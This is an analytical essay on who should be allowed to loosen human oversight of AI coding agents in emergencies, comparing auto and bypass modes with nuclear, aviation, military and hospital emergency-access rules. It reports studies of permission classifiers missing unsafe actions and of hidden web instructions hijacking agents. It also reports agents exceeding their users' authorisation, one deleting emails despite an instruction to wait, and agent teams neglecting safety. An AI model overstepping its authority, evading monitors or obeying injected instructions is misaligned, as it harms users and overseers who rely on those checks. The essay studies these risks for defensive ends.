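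Outside researchers have found much lower detection rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when some jobs with similar names belonged to other people. Auto mode stopped 27 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions, or 19 percent. Some of the unsafe actions it let through were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. But the classifier also missed about 70 percent of the unsafe actions it reviewed.

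One of their four task types, restarting unhealthy services, resembles the payment outage. Auto mode blocked 13 of the 40 safe actions in these tasks and stopped only 1 of the 4 unsafe ones. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the 13 unnecessary blocks suggest that the classifier could noticeably slow a repair. Ji and colleagues point out that their stress test isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent and reflects how auto mode behaved in April 2026. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of simulated attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

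| Test | Bad actions that people stopped | Bad actions that auto mode stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | 14% | 89% |
| Anthropic: real cases of overstepping | Not tested | 83% |
| Yan: everyday actions nobody requested | 60% | Not tested |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | Not tested | 19% |

Only the first test compared people and auto mode on the same actions, so nobody knows how people would have done on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, where the right answer often depended on who owned a job. Engineers who know the system might do far better than the classifier, but others might do no better.

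Low attack success rates don't always show that the classifier is working. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, the average success rate was only 0.09 percent, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of the attacks.

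An automated check can improve if it has better information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. They used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so they were testing auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks. When they kept the same models but replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model what changed, harm fell to 6.9 percent. The system blocked only 2 percent of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

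Wu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the copy can't undo effects outside it, such as a request to a remote service. The agent could test a new configuration file this way. The shop most needs to test changes to the live payment servers, but the agent could do that only if the shop keeps a realistic copy of them.

### When control returns to a person

Auto mode goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocks, so the engineer may suddenly have to judge a command after forty steps that nobody read. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that people who supervise a system that rarely fails may struggle to understand the source of a failure and choose the right response. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

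An engineer who has made the repairs by hand knows what has been tried and what the next command should do. One who takes over at step forty-one has to work this out from a log while the shop keeps losing sales. The approval prompt shows the latest command, but the mistake may be a wrong diagnosis at step six.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments. People with more automation generally performed better and had less work while it functioned, but when it failed they tended to do worse and be less aware of what was happening. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis ranked the results of each experiment instead of pooling effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show how much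 slower an engineer would be.

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, although only six of the experiments made that comparison. A coding agent that proposes commands is already choosing actions, even in Manual mode. An engineer who has repeatedly approved commands without reading them is hardly better prepared to take over than one who was never asked. The engineer could stay more involved by having the agent list the likely causes and possible fixes, and then choosing a fix.

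Researchers still dispute whether the effect holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested trained operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues object that in that study a plant valve failed, not the automation helping the operators. They also suspect that the study had too few crews to detect a difference, and note that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. But they concede that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and consider the question open.

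A newer experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, supports the original finding. Participants managed simulated air traffic with an automated aid that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, and those with less automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. This was also a simulation, and none of these experiments used an AI agent, but engineers supervising an agent have the same basic task of stepping in after a long period when everything seemed fine.

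### Replacing a check and removing one

The colleague's proposal to switch off the approvals could mean moving the agent from Manual to auto mode or from Manual to bypass. People describe both as giving the agent more autonomy, and in both the agent stops waiting for the engineer before most steps. Their effects on safety can be opposite. Suppose the agent proposes 100 clearly dangerous commands, and the engineer has already answered more than 50 prompts. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, the number that would run is:

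| Mode | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|
| Manual, with a tired engineer | 95 |
| Bypass | 100 |
| Auto | 11 |

For this engineer, bypass removes a check that was barely working, while auto replaces it with a much better one. For an engineer who reads every command and would catch 95 of the 100, both changes reduce protection, and bypass is by far the more dangerous. The case for auto mode depends on how carefully the engineer is reviewing commands, and few people can judge that about themselves at the end of a long night.

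Dangerous commands in an outage are also unlikely to be so obvious. Restarting the wrong server or rolling back one version too far looks much like a proper repair, so the classifier's performance may be closer to what Ji and colleagues found than to 89 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The engineer could follow that advice by reviewing the agent's repair plan once and requiring approval only for the steps that change something. If the colleague still wants to drop those approvals, the engineer should ask what will check the commands instead.

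## Who may loosen oversight

If the shop's agent is Claude Code, the engineer can switch it from Manual to auto mode with a few key presses, unless an administrator has blocked that mode. But being able to change a setting doesn't entitle someone to change it. *Ability* is access to the control, *authority* is the right to use it under the organisation's rules, *knowledge* is understanding what the change will do, and *accountability* is having to answer for the result.

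Each of the four can belong to a different person:

| | At the shop | At a nuclear power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The engineer, who is logged in to the agent | The operator at the controls |
| Authority | The head of operations | A senior operator, or a manager above them |
| Knowledge | The developer who wrote the payment software | The senior operator for the plant's limits, and engineers for an unusual accident |
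| Accountability | The owner, who answers to customers and the bank | The company that holds the licence |

Suppose that undoing last week's release would charge some customers twice. The developer knows this but is asleep. The head of operations could approve looser oversight without knowing about the risk, and the engineer could loosen oversight without asking anyone. The owner would have to explain the double charges. In a very small company, one person may have the knowledge, authority, access and responsibility, but most organisations have to decide whose agreement is needed when these are split between people.

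### Breaking a reactor's licence in an emergency

American nuclear regulators faced this decision in the early 1980s. A reactor's licence comes with *technical specifications*, which limit how the crew may operate the plant and set out what to do when equipment fails. At that time the rules did not allow the crew to depart from these specifications under any circumstances.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had exposed the problem. The plant's accumulators were tanks that used nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor. The crew needed to shut them off to keep nitrogen out of the core, according to NRC (1982), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the plant's specifications prohibited this while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the situation during licensing.

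The NRC gave other examples of rules that could hinder a crew in an emergency. Emergency procedures can conflict when several systems fail together. A routine equipment test can fall due during an accident and distract the crew, or put equipment out of use when they need it.

The NRC published its final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), in April 1983. Paragraph (x) allows departures from the licence in an emergency, and paragraph (y) covers who must approve them. By 2026 the rule had a close counterpart for plants licensed under a newer part of the regulations. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, sets these conditions in paragraph (h), as of July 2026:

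- There is an emergency.
- The action is reasonable.
- The plant needs it immediately to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".
- At least a senior operator approves it before anyone acts. Some newer plants have "generally licensed" operators instead, and there one of them can approve it.

The payment outage would fail this test, because lost sales don't endanger public health and safety. Even if the shop's own policy replaced that condition with "serious harm to customers", the outage would still fail, because the engineer already knows of an alternative that keeps the approvals, which is to switch to a backup payment processor.

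The case for loosening oversight in a crisis needs the premise that no safer way to save the time exists. A nuclear crew has an easier condition to meet, because it only has to find that no alternative is immediately apparent. This suits an emergency, when nobody has time for a complete search, but it also gives the most freedom to people who know the fewest alternatives. It therefore matters a lot who looks for them. For a related reason, Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wanted a senior operator to make the decision. He understood that ordinary reactor operators were neither trained nor tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications.

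The nuclear rule is also narrower than a change of mode. It permits a particular action that departs from the licence but leaves the rest of the licence in force. The equivalent for an agent would be approving one command that the shop's policy normally forbids. An engineer who switches the agent to a looser mode is approving commands nobody has seen yet, and the nuclear rule doesn't provide for that.

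### Who else has to agree

A review group that examined the lessons of Three Mile Island recommended a firm policy on licences in emergencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) followed the recommendation with exceptions, including its decision not to require agreement from the most senior people available at both the plant and the NRC.

The NRC gave several reasons for not requiring its own staff to agree. Their agreement would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure. It would also tend to move the burden of safety from the plant to the regulator, possibly to an NRC employee at the site who was not qualified to judge the action. These reasons also count against making the shop call its AI provider for permission during an outage. The provider's support staff know the agent but not the shop's servers, and the shop might feel less responsible once they had agreed.

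The person who approves a departure also needs some assurance about what will happen afterwards. Without it, a cautious operator might never use the power, and the problem seen at Three Mile Island would return. The Commission intended to review each use of the rule carefully, but to penalise a plant only if its action was unreasonable in the circumstances. Commissioner Roberts voted for the proposal and stressed that the agency should consider those circumstances carefully before any enforcement (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The Commission admitted that its proposal gave no significant guidance on which situations justified a departure, and asked for comments on this.

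It is less clear whether a senior manager needs the licensed operator's agreement. The 1982 proposal required a licensed operator to get a senior operator's agreement before acting. The final rule requires a departure to be approved "as a minimum, by a licensed senior operator". That could mean that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it, or that a senior operator must always be among those who do.

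In NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), which was draft guidance for the industry, the staff chose the first reading. Under this reading, if more senior people are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. The staff said this had been the agency's position since 1983, which it had repeated in a 1986 letter to a power company.

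The confusion came from a template for plants' security plans, written by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute. Under the template, the highest-ranking official, such as the emergency director, needed approval from a licensed senior operator. NRC staff had approved the template in 2004, and some in the industry asked whether it contradicted the earlier position. The NRC replied in the draft that the template was one acceptable way to comply, and that each plant could decide whether to require both people. It issued the final guidance on 29 October 2008, according to NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries*, fifteen days after the comment period closed.

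The draft's reading keeps the chain of command clear, whereas two people who must both agree can argue while the reactor heats up. But that reading lets the decision move away from the person trained to make it. The draft did not address Gilinsky's worry about ordinary operators, which applies at least as strongly to a manager who has never held a licence.

For AI agents, the template seems the better model. Suppose the head of operations calls and tells the engineer to "just put it on autonomous". That order would be enough under the draft's reading, but under the template the engineer could refuse, perhaps because the agent still has access to the customer database. Asking for the engineer's agreement takes almost no time, since the engineer is already on the phone and has to make the change. However, an overcautious engineer could prolong the outage.

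Authority can also move during a crisis. NRC's *Onsite Emergency Response Capabilities* (2013), written after the Fukushima accident, found that American nuclear plants differed on who makes decisions once an accident becomes severe. At plants designed by Westinghouse, authority passed from the control room to a technical support centre. At Combustion Engineering plants it stayed in the control room, and at boiling water reactors it varied from plant to plant. No regulation then required a plant to specify who had the final say in a severe accident, or how that authority passed from one person to another.

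The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. When an incident manager joins the call at 3:30 a.m., the engineer and the manager may each assume that the other is making the decisions about the agent. A sentence in the on-call instructions saying who decides would prevent this.

### Pilots and the Pentagon

In American aviation, the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft (14 CFR 91.3). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart, without anyone's approval, from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

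Pilots come closer than most people to having ability, authority, knowledge and accountability together. They are at the controls, they have trained for emergencies, and they will have to explain their decisions afterwards. A wrong decision also endangers them. An engineer supervising an agent from home has the ability, and perhaps the authority, but may know little about the part of the system that has failed, and a wrong decision will mostly hurt other people.

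The US Department of Defense instead gives the power to make an exception to a top official. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before military use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver lets a weapon go ahead without the usual review, rather than changing a setting on a weapon already in use. At the shop, the closest equivalent would be installing a new agent during the outage without testing it.

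The review applies only to weapons that meet the directive's definitions, so the definitions affect how often anyone needs a waiver. They were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

| | Nuclear plant | Aircraft | Pentagon directive |
|---|---|---|---|
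| Who decides | At least a senior operator | The pilot in command | The Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| When | During the emergency, before the action | During the emergency | Before the weapon enters use |
| Reason | Immediate protection of public health and safety | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | Urgent military need |
| What the decision sets aside | A licence requirement, for a particular action | Flight rules, as far as the emergency requires | Senior review of the weapon |

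When there is less time, someone closer to the scene makes the decision. A pilot may have only seconds, but there is usually time to contact a senior official before fielding a weapon. Both rules for running systems limit the exception to what the emergency needs.

Nuclear plants now have a second exception, which mixes the two approaches by letting people far away choose the objective while the plant chooses the action. Under eCFR's *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, a plant may depart from its licence in a national security emergency to meet objectives that the national command authority designates through the NRC. As in the ordinary rule, the plant may do so only if no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. But the paragraph setting out this exception does not repeat the requirement that a senior operator approve the action.

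### One engineer at 3 a.m.

Suppose the outage starts at 3 a.m., when only one engineer is on call, and still costs the shop $1,000 a minute. The engineer has already stopped requiring approval for steps that only read logs, which leaves ten changes to approve at two minutes each. Who should be allowed to drop those approvals too?

The engineer knows more than anyone else about the current state of the repair, which is the best argument for letting the engineer loosen oversight. The engineer can see which commands the agent has run, which of them failed, and whether the remaining ones look routine, and can also decide immediately. But the engineer is tired, and would be removing a check on work that the engineer is responsible for. A senior operator at a nuclear plant usually approves something that another person wants to do, whereas here the engineer would propose the change, approve it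 and have less work as a result.

A senior official at home is under less pressure from the alarms and can consider options that the engineer may not have the authority to choose. The head of operations might accept an hour of lost sales, pay for the backup processor or put a notice on the website. An official who must answer for the result also has a good reason to ask hard questions. But it takes time to wake the official and explain the problem, and the official will mostly hear what the engineer thinks is important.

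If both have to agree, the shop gets the engineer's knowledge and the official's detachment, and an unwise change gets through only if both make a mistake. Suppose each would wrongly accept one unwise request in five. If they judged independently, both would accept only one in 25. But if the official simply trusts the engineer's account, the figure stays at one in five and the second approval only adds delay.

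The delay matters because the engineer on call keeps approving changes in the meantime. It might take 20 minutes to reach and brief the head of operations, but only 5 to get a quick second opinion from another engineer who knows the system.

| Who decides | Time saved if 10 changes remain | Time saved if 200 changes remain |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | 20 minutes | 400 minutes |
| The head of operations | None | 380 minutes |
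| The engineer and a colleague | 15 minutes | 395 minutes |

Permission to drop approvals is useful only if it arrives before the approvals would have been finished. The engineer can approve all ten changes before the head of operations has understood the question. In a long outage, a 20-minute wait for permission hardly matters, and a change in oversight that affects 200 commands deserves a senior person's attention anyway.

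A strict two-person rule blocks any loosening of oversight when the second engineer doesn't answer. If that engineer picks up within five minutes on 80 percent of nights, this happens in one outage out of five. Calling three people at once would reduce this to about 1 in 125 if their chances of answering were independent, but they often aren't. All three may be at the same event, or the fault that caused the outage may also have taken down the phones.

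The shop can avoid much of this if the head of operations decides in advance. The head of operations and the developer could list the commands the agent may run without approval, the servers it may touch, and the conditions under which this applies. At 3 a.m. the engineer would only have to judge whether those conditions hold. The nuclear rule works similarly. Regulators wrote the conditions beforehand, a trained person at the plant applies them, and regulators examine the decision later.

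For a change outside the list, the engineer should need a second person, and should keep approving commands if nobody answers. With ten changes left, the most that this can cost the shop is $20,000. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a mistake that could corrupt customers' payment records. It would not be reasonable if people might die in the meantime. An engineer in a hospital or at an emergency dispatch centre needs something like the pilot's power to act alone, limited to the action that the emergency requires. (Hospitals have long experience with emergency access to patient records, and with its misuse.)

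### Many may tighten, few may loosen

Organisations can require less authority to tighten oversight than to loosen it. A junior engineer who has a bad feeling about the agent could then switch it back to Manual without permission. The argument for this rule is that tightening oversight by mistake usually wastes some time, while loosening it by mistake can cause irreversible damage. Tightening also takes less knowledge, because the engineer only has to know that somebody should look at the agent, not what is wrong with it.

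The new nuclear regulations contain a version of this asymmetry. Software may refuse a demand for power, but only a licensed person may approve a departure from the licence. Some plants automatically adjust their output to match demand from the grid, which is called load following. eCFR permits this only if an automatic protection system with cautious settings, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation.

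The rule can cause harm, and people who favour it tend to underestimate how much. Waymo's cars waited for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout, and some blocked streets that emergency crews needed. At Three Mile Island, obeying the specifications was the stricter course, and it would have left the accumulators connected. Tightening oversight mid-task can be particularly harmful. If the agent is moving payment records between two databases and somebody makes it wait for approval halfway, new payments may go to one database while the website reads from the other.

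Needless tightening also becomes more likely as more people are allowed to tighten oversight. Suppose ten people can tighten the agent's oversight, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so needlessly in any given outage. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent. If needless tightening prolongs an outage by 20 minutes, the expected cost is about $3,700 per outage. A bad change could cost $500,000, so the arrangement pays for itself if it prevents at least one such change in about 140 outages. That seems plausible for an agent with access to payment records, but not for one that can only restart a web server.

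The shop can reduce this drawback by setting different rules for restoring an earlier level and for loosening oversight. If somebody tightens oversight by mistake, the engineer in charge should be able to return to the previous level without waking the head of operations, as long as the earlier approval still covers it. Otherwise one nervous observer could impose a 20-minute delay that nobody at the scene can end.

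When everyone is allowed to step in, each person may leave it to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

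A single agent tended to favour safety, but a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, often did not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harm they found.

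Srinivasan and colleagues then tested different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with power to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average across the models, though the effect was uneven. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with written safety requirements and raised the share by about 32 points.

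The safety lead in this experiment was an AI agent, and it could make the program safer but not relax anyone's oversight. The effects were also smaller and less consistent in a second task, building a news recommender. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about engineers in an outage. Still, diffusion of responsibility is a familiar problem in human groups, and the remedy is easy to copy. The shop could let everybody tighten oversight and make one person responsible for watching the agent and deciding when to tighten it. When only one engineer is on call, the job falls to that engineer.

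### What the agent itself may do

The agent may be best able to predict which of its next steps will only read logs, so it could usefully propose a change to its own oversight. A deployer could also let it make the change itself. Claude Code prevents this by having the surrounding program enforce the mode, but a deployer who builds its own agent has to decide whether to allow it.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well agents respect limits imposed only by an instruction. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. They turned these into 286 tasks and ran each with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs. In one task, the user asked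 the agent to diagnose a coding error and consult an online forum. The agent found the fix, but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. The best combination of model and program did so in 10.5 percent and the worst in 26.6 percent. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to cause overstepping, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the agents were able to take them but not authorized to. An agent that could change its own oversight level would be in the same position.

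In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at a rate of 23.5 percent under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6 percent when a hidden malicious instruction was used to make them overstep. In a crisis, a failing payment service and an impatient engineer would be ordinary pressures too. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. A deployer therefore can't assume that an agent will respect its limits better if it thinks for longer.

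Agents overstepped their authority in 14.0 percent of runs when they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6 percent when they did not. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a correlation, and it may partly reflect the kinds of task in which agents ask. Their simulated user answered whenever an agent asked and refused every action outside the agent's authority, whereas a real engineer at 3 a.m. may take ten minutes to reply and then approve whatever the agent suggests.

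An agent can't take over accountability either. After OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails, she asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes its answer: "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The apology did not restore the emails, and the agent had nothing to lose by making it. The answer also isn't good evidence of why the agent deleted them, because Yue had just restated the instruction in her question.

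The major providers have written the asymmetric rule into their guidance for models. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, and to be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. If another agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself.

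OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. A user can unlock only what the higher levels allow. Text in a file, web page or tool output has no authority by default, so an instruction in an error log to skip approvals should have no effect.

Such guidance creates a problem for an honest engineer in a hurry. Both the engineer and an attacker would write "This is an emergency, stop asking me", and the model often cannot tell who typed it. It therefore risks delaying a real repair by being sceptical or helping an intruder by being trusting. The engineer can avoid the problem by changing the setting in the surrounding program, which can check who is logged in and whether that person is allowed to select the mode. Training a model to be cautious about such requests is still worthwhile as a second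 layer of protection.

A sensible division would let the agent tighten its own oversight freely, by stopping or by asking for approval when it doesn't have to. The agent could also propose loosening oversight, as researchers on adaptive automation recommended a system do before taking on more, but only a person could make the change. The proposal should be specific enough for the engineer to judge, such as "May I restart the three payment servers, one at a time, without asking before each?" rather than "May I work autonomously?" Because the agent chooses which facts to present, the engineer should check its claims independently when the change matters, for example by looking at which servers the agent can reach.

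### When the provider and the customer disagree

All of this assumes that the shop can decide for itself how loosely to run its agent, but the provider may have set its own limits. A customer with enough power may refuse to accept them. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

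The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon has the authority to conduct military operations and must answer for them, while Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. Neither side could claim all four things that a decision to loosen oversight requires.

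The same disagreement could arise on a smaller scale at the shop if the provider disabled a mode that the shop's emergency plan relied on. The shop can find out beforehand which limits it may lift itself, which the provider controls, and whether the provider can change them without notice. If the contract doesn't cover this, the emergency plan should work with the strictest mode the provider might impose.

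## How temporary exceptions become permanent

An engineer who switches off the agent's approvals during an outage probably means to switch them back on afterwards. But by Sunday morning the payment service works, the engineer is asleep, and nothing visibly goes wrong if the approvals stay off. Hospitals have had a similar problem for at least twenty years, because staff sometimes need a patient's record that the access rules block.

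### Emergency access to patient records

*Emergency access* is a deliberate way past normal restrictions, open to named people in an emergency and reviewed afterwards. People often call it "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* sets out the steps in one current product:

1. The clinician finds the patient, asks for access and selects the option stating that the patient's safety requires it.
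2. The software warns that this route is only for emergencies and that it will log the event.
3. The clinician continues, and the record stays open until they log out.
4. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every such access. The patient gets an email if registered.

Nobody has to approve the access beforehand, so a doctor can look up an unconscious patient's allergies in seconds. The safeguards are that the doctor must give a reason and the access is reviewed later. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic records, reports that some systems also make the clinician retype a password or repeat the procedure for each part of the record.

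Norwegian hospitals have a second, more general exception for legitimate work that nobody foresaw when the access rules were written. The clinician typically picks a reason from a list. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was huge and many of the reasons were preset or uninformative.

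Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral research at eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or 17 percent of the times they opened a record. They used true emergency access 67 times. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, reviewing the emergencies would take less than a day. Reviewing the general exceptions would take about 4,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 28 people.

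Some staff also stopped thinking about the reasons they gave. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the people who used the exception most did not consciously choose a reason. In interviews with 17 heavy users for an internal project, about half called the procedure irritating and the rest said you get used to it.

Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined four hospital trusts in 2014. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* ("Management and control of access to health information in electronic patient records") found that the software accepted any word or character as a reason for access. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs for snooping on its own initiative. The University Hospital of North Norway made 45 log checks in three years, while Oslo University Hospital alone had more than 100 million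 record look-ups a year. The trust in Bergen did review its emergency accesses every month, which is possible only while emergencies remain rare.

Software can reduce the number of look-ups that people have to review. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how unusual they were. It gave 150 a particularly high score, and managers followed up 29 of those. But a program that flags unusual behaviour will tend to miss an exception that everyone uses.

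### What an uneventful record can show

Suppose the shop drops the agent's approvals in one outage and nothing breaks. In the next outage, the colleague has a stronger argument for dropping them again, and by the fifth, nobody objects. People treat each uneventful outage as evidence that the approvals were unnecessary, but it is very weak evidence if the harm they prevent is rare.

If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* uses in a row cause no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 3 percent and 100 uses, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. A hundred harmless uses therefore rule out harm rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. If the true rate were 1 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of no harm in 100 uses.

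| Uneventful uses in a row | Highest harm rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger numbers, dividing three by the number of uses gives nearly the same answer. The shop would need about 750 good changes before dropping the last ten approvals. That amounts to 75 uneventful outages, and people are likely to stop worrying long before then.

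The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. If the shop detects only one harmful change in ten, 100 uses with no detected harm are compatible with a harm rate of almost 30 percent. Riksrevisjonen thought it would be nearly a matter of chance whether the Norwegian trusts discovered snooping, so a year with no detected cases was weak evidence that none had occurred. An agent's mistake can also go unnoticed, for example if it corrupts a few payment records that no customer checks until the end of the month.

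Dropping a check also removes a source of warnings. An engineer who rejects a bad command has seen a near miss and can tell others about it. Without the approval step, the team may learn of bad commands only from the damage they do. Meanwhile everyone remembers the delays the approvals caused, so whoever wants to restore them has to argue for bringing back those delays to prevent a harm that nobody has seen.

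### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People gradually come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal because it repeatedly happens without causing a disaster. Vaughan worked largely from documents and testimony gathered by the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

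Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings, but it did on several early flights. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. In 1985, after worse damage, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal constraint on launches, and then regularly waived it. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

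The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. By the same calculation as for the shop, 24 safe flights are compatible with a disaster on about one flight in eight. Even this calculation gives the safety record too much weight, because Challenger took off in weather 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any previous launch, and much of the earlier experience came from conditions less likely to damage the seals.

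Vaughan concluded that the people involved did not knowingly break the rules. They followed NASA's procedures, and each decision to accept some damage made slightly more damage look acceptable the next time. A Norwegian nurse who clicks through the exception screen at least knows that it is an exception, and the hospital can count the clicks, but at NASA the standard itself had changed. The same would happen at the shop if the team copied the agent's settings from the last outage into its normal configuration. A new engineer would then have no reason to think the agent had ever needed approval.

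### Standing exceptions in Claude Code

AI agents make it easy to turn one convenient approval into a lasting one. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Allow rules reflect everyday convenience rather than crises, as does the quarter of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. Someone who starts a session in bypass mode has usually not met an emergency yet, and many users presumably meant their allow rules to last. But the figures do show how loosening accumulates. An allow rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so the share of users with a rule can keep rising even if nobody writes more than one.

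Old exceptions can also return when the user changes modes. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Suppose an engineer once allowed all Python commands to save time. Months later, worried about the agent's behaviour during an outage, the engineer switches from auto to Manual to tighten oversight. Python scripts now run without a classifier check or an approval prompt. Anyone who plans to fall back on Manual in an emergency should delete these rules beforehand.

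### When the rule was wrong

Some exceptions persist because the original rule was badly set. In DIPS, the record system Hystad studied, the standard list of reasons for an exception includes teaching, enquiries from patients and requests for documents from insurers. These are ordinary hospital tasks that the rules left out. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access should follow the process of caring for a patient, which is often too unpredictable for fixed rules.

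On this view, frequent exceptions are evidence about what to change. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their log gave starting points for meeting the same needs without an exception. Anthropic likewise made auto mode the default after studying how users handled approval prompts. Its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing all checks. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a classifier block, so engineers who would otherwise have bypassed all checks now have one that sometimes blocks an action.

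When repeated exceptions to a rule have caused no harm so far, the rule may be bad or the exceptions may be normalized deviance. The reasons for the exceptions and the pattern of their use are better evidence of which it is than the lack of harm, which is found in both cases. A bad rule tends to lead to the same exception again and again, for a reason that someone could have written down in advance. Normalized deviance tends to spread to new kinds of action while the reasons get vaguer.

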